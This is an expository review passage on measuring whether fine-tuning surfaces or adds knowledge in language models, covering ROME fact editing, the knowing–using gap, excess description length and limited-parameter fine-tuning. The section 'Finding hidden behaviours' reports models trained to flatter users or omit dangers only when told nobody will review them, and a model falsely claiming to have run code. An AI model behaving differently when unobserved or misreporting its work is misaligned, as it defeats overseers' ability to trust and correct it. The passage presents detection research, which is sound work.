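In their results on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, adding noise to any single component of OLMo 3's first layer produced at least 85 per cent of the gain from adding noise to the whole network. If a change almost anywhere helps about equally, its location is little evidence of where the ability is.

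Selecting among noisy copies of a model can raise its score without revealing any ability. On a chemistry task, selected copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 24.9 per cent accuracy, while ordinary sampling and voting never got above 6.9 per cent. But the selected copies named the most common type of reaction for 76 per cent of the test questions, and naming it every time would have scored 31.9 per cent.

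This would be a serious problem for facts if researchers chose and tested copies on the same questions. Among 5,000 noisy copies of the hospital's base model, a few might output by luck that tarvolin causes hearing loss. Choosing copies with questions about some drugs and testing them with questions about others would remove most of that luck and test held-out facts, but neither team ran such a test. Their tasks were in mathematics, programming, story writing, chemistry and image recognition or understanding.

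A positive result would show that a model's stored facts are easy to bring out, but not that adaptive fine-tuning brings them out, because training on domain text changes the weights in directions that depend on the text's content.

### Writing one false fact into a model

A large improvement from a modest change to the weights doesn't prove that the model already had the knowledge, although small wrappers, stable singular values and gains from noise can all suggest that it did. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) give a counterexample in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, where a small, calculated change to one matrix made a model assert falsehoods, such as that the Space Needle is in Paris.

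*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* examines where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, recalls a fact. The experiment scrambled the model's representation of the subject in prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", so that the model no longer answered "Seattle", and then restored one internal state at a time. Restoring states in the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name was the most effective way to recover the answer, and the MLP blocks accounted for most of that effect.

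Meng and colleagues therefore treated one MLP matrix W as a lookup table. A vector k stands for the subject, and the matrix returns a vector that carries what the model associates with it. To insert a new fact they calculated the vector v that would make the model give the new answer, and then replaced W with

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, so that W′k = v

Λ is proportional to the difference between v and what the matrix currently returns for k. C summarises the vectors the matrix usually receives, and including it minimises the disturbance to other entries. The change is a single column multiplied by a single row, so it has rank one, meaning that its singular value decomposition has only one component.

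In 7,500 tests on GPT-2 XL, each with a different false fact, the edit almost always made the false answer more probable than the true one. The false answer was also more probable for 96.4 per cent of rephrased prompts, up from 24.7 per cent before editing. For similar subjects that the edit was not meant to change, the true answer was more probable 75.4 per cent of the time, down slightly from 78.1 per cent. After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that Curie worked with a fellow physician and invented the first vaccine. It still described Robert Millikan, another physicist, as working in astronomy.

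GPT-2 is very unlikely to have learned from its training text that Curie worked in medicine. The edit added that claim with about the simplest change that can be made to a matrix. The small adapters that learned up to 3,000 unfamiliar facts in Llama 3.1 also suggest that small changes can add knowledge. A small weight change or a small number of trained parameters may limit how much new knowledge a model can have gained, but neither can show that the model gained none.

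The edit relied on a great deal of existing knowledge. GPT-2 already had some representation of Curie and of medicine, and it needed only a link between them. Many of the facts in a domain corpus are links of this kind. A base model trained on separate texts about tarvolin and about hearing loss still lacks the fact that tarvolin causes hearing loss. A corpus full of unfamiliar concepts might require larger changes. The edit is also "small" only in the sense that it has one part, and the numbers in that part could be large.

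The size of a change to a model's weights is a poor guide to what knowledge it adds. Gan and Isola altered every weight with noise, which added no facts, while Meng and colleagues added a fact by altering one matrix.

### Facts that a model memorises but cannot use

Editing a fact in one direction may leave the reverse unchanged, because the model stores the two directions separately and each needs its own edit. After an edit that moves the Space Needle to Paris, for example, the model may still name it when asked for Seattle's iconic landmark. *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (Dai, Rao and colleagues, 2026) shows that facts learned through ordinary fine-tuning can have a similar weakness.

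In one study, researchers took facts from biomedical and academic databases and checked that Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models mostly didn't know them: the models answered 6 per cent or less of the questions correctly. The researchers then used LoRA to fine-tune each model on 1,000 facts in question-and-answer form, for example that the gene IGFBP3 is expressed in the embryo and that the drug mecasermin targets IGFBP3. After training, the models recalled at least 97 per cent of the facts. They scored between 5 and 18 per cent on questions that required combining two facts, such as which drug targets the genes expressed in the embryo.

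Dai and colleagues call this the knowing–using gap. More training closed it only sometimes. When each run trained a model with LoRA on the facts behind a single question, the model memorised the facts after about 10 passes, but it learned to chain them in only around a third of runs, after about 16 passes. The gap probably persists because the training loss falls to almost zero once a model can state a fact, which leaves little training signal to make the fact usable elsewhere.

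A test called self-patching checks whether the missing knowledge was inside the model. While the model processes a chained question, the test copies the model's internal vector for the first entity ("embryo" in the example) from one layer, inserts it at another, and lets the model continue. This adds no new information, so if a wrong answer becomes correct, the model already had a usable representation at the wrong layer. The test tries every pair of layers and counts a question as recovered if any pair produces the right answer.

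The table gives results for the biomedical facts, in per cent.

| Model | Single facts recalled | Chained questions, no help | Asked to reason in two steps | Vector from an unrelated question | Self-patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 99.8 | 7.8 | 13.2 | 15.0 | 44.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 99.7 | 11.4 | 28.8 | 18.4 | 54.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.6 | 12.4 | 39.0 | 19.4 | 50.4 |

Across six models and both databases, self-patching multiplied accuracy on chained questions by 2.2 to 6.2. The most effective patches moved a vector from an early or late layer into a middle one. Dai and colleagues conclude that the model stores the facts in layers where its reasoning process, which runs mostly in the middle layers, doesn't use them.

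The recovery figures are upper limits, as the team acknowledges. Qwen2.5 3B has 36 layers, which gives 1,296 pairs of layers, and a question counted as recovered if any one pair succeeded. The control with an unrelated vector allowed only one attempt per layer, because it inserted the vector at the layer it came from. This may explain part of the difference between the last two columns. A better control changed the position of the patched vector. On questions that Qwen2.5 7B had failed, patching at the entity's name recovered 64 per cent and patching at a random position recovered 14 per cent, so luck cannot account for most of the effect.

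Dai and colleagues also built the idea into training by adding a term to the loss that pulls the middle-layer vector for an entity towards the vector from a later layer. Without any patching at test time, accuracy on chained questions rose from 9.6 to 18.7 per cent for Qwen2.5 3B, and from 13.2 to 15.7 per cent for Llama 3.2 3B. These gains are far below what self-patching suggested was possible. Asking the largest Qwen model for the answer in two steps achieved about 70 per cent of the improvement from self-patching, which resembles the way thinking helped other models recall Wikipedia facts.

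A model can learn facts in training and fail to use them, so a poor score after adaptation does not show that training added nothing. Suppose the model learns from the hospital's notes that a tablet contains tarvolin and that tarvolin can cause hearing loss. It may repeat both facts and still leave out hearing loss when a doctor asks about the tablet. Hitachi's adapted model had a related problem. It could recall much of the manuals' content but often failed to reason with it.

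It also means that the knowledge a model needs help to use can come from earlier fine-tuning as well as from pretraining. If the hospital trains its model on one year's notes and then on the next year's, the second round could make a fact stored in the first round usable. Researchers who compared only the base model with the final one would correctly conclude that training had added the fact, but they would miss that the second round had only exposed it.

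## Can surfacing and adding be measured separately?

The size of a change to a model's weights does not show whether training added facts, since even a small change can add them. Researchers have therefore tried to measure how much training a model needs to reach a given score. A model that already has an ability should need less information from the training data, and fewer changes to its weights, than one that must learn it from nothing. Measures of both quantities exist, but their developers tested them mainly on skills and behaviours, not on facts in domain text.

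### Why accuracy and loss are not enough

Suppose two base models get all ten questions about tarvolin wrong, and after the same training both get nine right. One had stored the answers before training and the other had not, but their scores are identical. Accuracy depends only on the answer a model gives, so it does not distinguish a model that assigns the right answer a probability of 2 per cent from one that assigns it a probability near zero.

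Loss does reflect that difference, but it has a similar weakness. A model that stored a fact in one context may give it almost no probability in another, so its loss on an ordinary question can start as high as that of a model without the fact. Training can then bring both losses down to the same level. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out that a latent ability can look the same as an absent one if we compare only the models' behavior before training. They propose measuring how much information the model takes from the data while its loss falls.

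### Excess description length

Their measure is easiest to understand as a problem of sending messages. Alice has a set of questions and their answers, or labels, while Bob has only the questions. Both have the same base model and have agreed on every detail of the training procedure.

1. Alice's model assigns a probability p to the correct label for the first question. She sends the label in a code based on the model's probabilities, which costs −log₂ p bits, the same as the model's loss on that label.
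2. Bob decodes the label with his identical model.
3. Both train their models on that label, so the two copies stay identical.
4. They repeat this for every question.

Bob ends up with Alice's trained model, although she never sent him its weights. The total cost of her messages is the sum of each label's loss just before the model trained on it. Some of that cost was unavoidable, because even the finished model can't predict new labels perfectly. Excess description length (EDL) subtracts this part:

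EDL = Σᵢ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n · L(θ*)

Here ℓ is the loss on label yᵢ for question xᵢ, θᵢ₋₁ is the weights just before training on that label, n is the number of labels, and L(θ*) is the final model's average loss on test labels. If Alice and Bob make more passes through the data, only the first counts towards the sum, because Bob has all the labels by the end of it. On a graph, EDL is the area between the first pass's loss curve and a horizontal line at the final test loss.

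As an invented example, two training runs have ten labels each. In the fast run, the losses are 4 bits, 1 bit and then 0.5 bits for each of the other eight labels, and the final test loss is 0.5 bits. In the slow run, the losses are 4, 4, 3.5, 3.5, 3, 3, 2.5, 2.5, 2 and 2 bits, and the final test loss is 2 bits.

- Fast run: 9 − (10 × 0.5) = 4 bits
- Slow run: 30 − (10 × 2) = 10 bits

The fast run looks more like surfacing, because the model improved more while absorbing less information, but neither number is proof by itself. The 4 bits could be a new rule simple enough to learn from a label or two, such as a code that the hospital's clerks put on every case of drug-induced hearing loss. The 10 bits could reflect stored knowledge that emerged slowly because the learning rate was low. Donoway and colleagues acknowledge that EDL depends on the training algorithm, so comparisons between models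 or tasks should keep the algorithm fixed.

EDL can also be negative. Donoway and colleagues prove that its expected value is at least zero if the training and test examples come from the same distribution and no update, on average, raises the model's expected loss on new data. Training for too long can break the second condition. If further passes in the fast run made the model overfit and raised its test loss to 1.2 bits, EDL would be 9 − 12 = −3 bits, because the model's predictions would be worse than they were on average during the first pass. Chance can also push a single result slightly below zero.

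A positive result doesn't rule out forgetting. The test set covers only the task or domain, so the hospital's model could learn thousands of bits from clinical notes and forget contract law, and the forgetting wouldn't affect its EDL.

### What counts as information

Donoway and colleagues use several simplified cases to show what EDL includes. In one, the labels are random. If there are four possible labels and the model starts by giving them equal probability, encoding each one takes 2 bits and encoding ten takes 20. The trained model may have memorised all ten, but encoding new labels with it still takes 2 bits each, or 20 bits for ten, so EDL is 20 − 20 = 0.

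This result makes sense for a skill but is awkward for facts, because many facts are like random labels. Knowing the Human Phenotype Ontology's identifier for ataxia does not help a model predict the identifier for another symptom. A model could memorise hundreds of identifiers and still have an EDL near zero if the test covered only other terms. A test of factual learning therefore has to cover the same facts in new wording.

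In another toy model, a rule applies to a share π of inputs and lowers the loss on each by Δ bits, so learning it lowers the average loss by π × Δ bits per example. Suppose one clinical note in 10,000 mentions tarvolin's effect on hearing, and knowing about the effect lowers the loss on that note by 10 bits. The average loss then falls by 0.001 bits per note. A model could surface or add many rare facts with hardly any effect on the average loss.

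Format learning can make adding look like surfacing at first. If every answer in the training data begins "The answer is", the model learns the phrase within a few examples and its loss drops quickly, even if it needs thousands more to learn the subject. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the tokens that contain the answer. Format and similar cues can account for much of a gain. The Alignment Forum post *eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* reports that prompts with a few randomly labelled examples produced 53 to 93 per cent of the accuracy gain from prompts with many correctly labelled ones.

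Surfacing can be very fast when an example only has to select among abilities the model already has. Suppose a model assigns equal probability to eight ways of responding to a task, each of which would give a different answer to the first question. The correct answer has a probability of one eighth, so the model's loss on it is 3 bits. Seeing that answer rules out all but one way of responding, and the loss on every later answer is zero.

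In all these cases, EDL measures how much prediction improves, whatever the model learned. Its loss on test labels may fall because it learned a fact, learned a turn of phrase or found an accidental clue in the data, and the formula counts bits from each source equally.

### How the number changes with more data

Since a single value is ambiguous, Donoway and colleagues look at how EDL per example changes as the dataset grows. The invented runs show what they look for. Suppose training stops after two, four, six, eight or ten labels, and take the loss on the next label as the test loss at that point. (After ten labels, use the final test losses given above.)

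| Labels | Fast run: total EDL | Fast run: EDL per label | Slow run: total EDL | Slow run: EDL per label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 bits | 2.00 | 1 bit | 0.50 |
| 4 | 4 bits | 1.00 | 3 bits | 0.75 |
| 6 | 4 bits | 0.67 | 6 bits | 1.00 |
| 8 | 4 bits | 0.50 | 10 bits | 1.25 |
| 10 | 4 bits | 0.40 | 10 bits | 1.00 |

EDL per label falls steadily in the fast run, the pattern Donoway and colleagues associate with surfacing. In the slow run it rises before it falls, as they expect when a model has to learn something new.

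They also expect total EDL to be small relative to the improvement when training surfaces knowledge and large when it adds knowledge. The fast run absorbed 4 bits and lowered the loss by 3.5 bits per label, a ratio of about 1.1. The slow run absorbed 10 bits and lowered the loss by 2 bits per label, a ratio of 5. We can read this ratio as a number of labels. The slow run absorbed as many bits as a model whose loss stayed at 4 bits for five labels and then dropped straight to 2.

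The rising pattern comes from tasks with many separate parts. Suppose there are K equally common concepts, the model learns each one from a single example, and knowing a concept saves Δ bits. After n examples, the expected EDL is about

EDL ≈ Δ [K(1 − e^(−n/K)) − n e^(−n/K)]

Early examples contribute little because most test questions concern concepts that have not yet appeared in training. With 1,000 concepts, EDL per example peaks after about 1,790 examples, and total EDL eventually approaches 1,000Δ.

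This makes the pattern hard to apply to facts. Suppose the base model has already stored 1,000 side effects but can recall each one only after a clinical note mentions it. The same formula applies, with a smaller Δ if the model already gives the stored facts some probability. EDL per example would rise and then fall even though training added no knowledge. A rise therefore shows that the model had many separate things to learn or unlock, but not whether it learned or unlocked them. A steady fall is more informative, because it is hard to see how a model could learn 1,000 unrelated new facts from the first few examples.

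Donoway and colleagues report both patterns in experiments on arithmetic and reasoning with Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and a model trained on simple stories. Shuffling the labels reduced EDL to nearly zero. In the most convincing experiment, the researchers first taught a model a related skill, such as multiplication written with operator signs. A task that had shown the adding pattern then showed the surfacing pattern, and the amount of information needed fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. Because the researchers had supplied the earlier knowledge themselves, they did not have to guess whether the model had it.

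*Bits That Count* (2026) also reports distinct patterns for the two kinds of learning in reading comprehension, science questions and instruction following. In many cases, a few bits from a single example produced a large part of a model's best performance. But most of these tasks depend at least partly on a shared skill, while facts about different drugs may have little in common.

### Counting the weights that training changes

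An earlier paper by Donoway and colleagues, *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), measured how many randomly chosen parameters must be trained to approach the performance of full fine-tuning. Training 10 to 100 parameters closed up to 50 per cent of the gap between the pretrained and fully fine-tuned models, while closing 95 per cent took thousands to tens of thousands. An S-shaped (logistic) curve described the relationship across tasks, model sizes and model families.

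Fine-tuning that changes very few parameters can't add much new knowledge. A 16-bit parameter can hold at most 16 bits of information, and in practice it holds less. In a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li estimated that language models store at most about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, or 200 bits in 100 parameters. Specifying one of the Human Phenotype Ontology's 18,961 concepts takes about 14 bits if all are equally likely, so 100 parameters would have room for about 14 identifiers. If training those parameters closes half of a large performance gap, the model probably already had most of the knowledge it needed.

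The argument weakens quickly as the number of parameters rises. Ten thousand parameters could store about 1,400 identifiers, and both small adapters and rank-one edits have added facts to models.

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* puts training examples, changed parameters and prompts on one scale. It defines a task's complexity, given a model, as the length of the shortest program that uses the model to reach a target score. The program has to include any training data or adapter weights it needs. Nobody can compute the minimum length, so the researchers searched for short programs to set an upper limit on it. Their tasks covered mathematics, translation and instruction following, and programs as small as 151 kilobytes produced strong performance on some of them.

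That is tiny compared with a model, but not compared with a list of facts. At 14 bits each, all 18,961 identifiers would take up about 34 kilobytes. A short program shows that a task needs little information beyond what the model holds, but that information could still be a few thousand facts that matter to a doctor.

Donoway and colleagues (2026) link EDL to the number of trained parameters. A small adapter starts to do worse than full fine-tuning when a training run has to store too many bits per trained parameter. They put this threshold at roughly 0.01 to 0.1 bits per parameter for surfacing and above 1 bit for adding. Surfacing therefore needs more parameters per bit, but it can need fewer in total because it involves so few bits. At these rates, 4 bits of surfacing would need 40 to 400 parameters, and 10,000 bits of adding would need up to 10,000. They say the theoretical basis for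 the thresholds is an open question.

### The training method changes the count

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on school-level maths problems by training only a few numbers. Their method changes the model's matrices along fixed random directions, and the trained numbers control the size of each change. All layers can share the same numbers, so the smallest possible update has one trained parameter.

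| Trained parameters | Reinforcement learning | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

The model, the task and the number of parameters are the same in each row, but reinforcement learning makes the ability look much easier to surface. Morris and colleagues suggest that supervised fine-tuning has to fit every token of an example solution, including details that don't matter, whereas a reward only indicates whether the answer was right. Adaptive fine-tuning probably has the same problem to a greater degree, because it trains the model to predict every word of a clinical note.

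Some of the gain probably comes from format. In another test set-up, the same model scored 88.2 per cent on these problems without training and 91.8 per cent with 13 trained parameters. On MATH500, a harder set of problems, the gain was larger, from 64.6 to 74.6 per cent, compared with 78.2 per cent after full fine-tuning. Thirteen parameters take up 26 bytes, too little to store much mathematics. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and needed only a different style, such as writing longer solutions. Llama needed around ten times as many parameters as Qwen for equivalent performance, and larger models generally needed fewer than small ones.

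### Finding hidden behaviours

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, used the same principle to look for behaviours that a model shows only in unusual situations. They trained a LoRA adapter on blatant examples of a behaviour, updating only a random share of the adapter's parameters, and compared it with an adapter in which every parameter could change.

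Kane and colleagues' clearest test used models whose training history was known. They trained five copies of Qwen3 8B to misbehave, for instance by leaving out obvious dangers or flattering a user's bad reasoning, but only when the instructions said that nobody would review the response. They trained five control copies to behave well regardless of the instructions. They could not distinguish the two groups using ten kinds of prompting attack. But when they trained 5 per cent of the parameters on examples of the bad behaviour, each copy with the hidden behaviour showed it more strongly than its control. The models learned nothing when they trained too few parameters, and the difference disappeared when they trained too many.

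They also tested Gemma 3 27B, which earlier researchers had found to express apparent distress after several rounds of conversation. As controls, they trained it to answer English questions in Greek and to mention birds in almost every sentence. With 5 per cent of the adapter's parameters, Gemma's distress score rose from 15 to 35 out of 100, close to the 39 it reached with all of them. Its scores for the two control behaviours stayed below 1, and it needed at least 25 per cent of the parameters to learn them to a similar degree.

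Gemma already showed some distress before training, but subtracting its starting score changes little. Training 5 per cent of the parameters raised the score by 20 points, compared with 24 for training all of them. The comparison with full training is less reliable because the fully trained model's score had peaked at 61 before falling. A second experiment avoids the problem of a high starting score, since Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored at most 1 on each of three behaviours before training. With 5 per cent of its parameters trained, it reached 64 per cent of its fully trained score for falsely claiming to have run code, but zero for lashing out at users and for recommending hard drugs. In a large search, another team had found prompts that triggered the false claims but none that triggered the other two behaviours.

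The percentages are of the adapter's parameters, not the whole model's, but they still amount to millions. They are not comparable with the 10 to 100 parameters in the 2025 study.

The control behaviours are the main difficulty in applying this experiment to knowledge. Gemma could already write Greek and had knowledge of birds. It lacked only the tendency to answer English questions in Greek. The experiment therefore separated a behaviour the model already tended towards from behaviours it was only capable of. A base model that has stored tarvolin's effect on hearing but never mentions it might look like the Greek control, and researchers would then mistake a high parameter count for evidence that training added the fact. Kane and colleagues also did not measure how often their method gives false alarms or misses a hidden behaviour.

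### Applying the measures to domain text

Each token in domain text can serve as the label for the text before it. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) apply nearly the same calculation to whole datasets, including raw text. They add up the loss above its final level to estimate how much learnable structure a dataset contains. But they start from random weights and leave pretrained models for later work.

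The result is only a rough estimate because the calculation subtracts one description length from another, and each is an upper limit on the true value, so the difference could be too high or too low. A more rigorous method, which trains a student model on text generated by a teacher model, usually gave estimates several times smaller, though the two methods tended to give similar rankings of datasets by how much structure they contained. Comparisons between similar runs are therefore safer than absolute bit counts.

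For a hospital's notes, the total loss would mostly measure how well the model had adapted to their topic and style, since these accounted for most of the fall in loss when Zhang and Wu adapted models to medical abstracts. Researchers should add up the loss only on tokens that complete a fact, such as "hearing loss" in "stopped tarvolin because of hearing loss". The test notes should state the same facts as the training notes in different words. Before training, researchers should sort the facts by whether the base model has already encoded them.

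The researchers could also use the order of the notes as a test. The model's loss on a fact's first mention measures how well the model predicts something the notes have not yet stated, so it works like a held-out fact test without removing anything from the text. They could train several copies on differently shuffled notes, so that each fact appears early in some runs and late in others. Suppose the average loss at first mention falls from 6 bits early in training to 3 bits late in training for encoded facts, and from 12 to 11 bits for facts that are not encoded. The encoded facts improved by 2 bits more per fact, a difference that better guessing and familiarity with the domain do not easily explain.

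They could then train adapters of several sizes on notes containing different numbers of facts, and ask closed-book questions afterwards.

| Measurement | Surfacing | Adding | Domain fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss when a fact first appears late in training, compared with early | Lower, mainly for encoded facts | Unchanged | Lower for all facts, encoded or not |
| Bits absorbed from repeated mentions | Few, and mainly for encoded facts | Many for facts not encoded | Few for any fact |
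| Trained parameters needed when the number of facts doubles | Little change, if one general improvement helps recall them all | Up to twice as many | Closed-book recall does not improve at any size |

The last row is the easiest to misread. A very small adapter may use all its capacity on abbreviations and note-taking style, which affect far more tokens than facts do. It could then fail to recall tarvolin's side effects even if the base model had stored them. So although success with a very small adapter would be good evidence of surfacing, failure would be only weak evidence that the model has to learn the facts from the notes.

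Partly stored facts would still be hard to classify, as they were in the experiment with ontology identifiers. Neither measure shows whether the last few bits complete a fact in the weights or only make it easier to retrieve.
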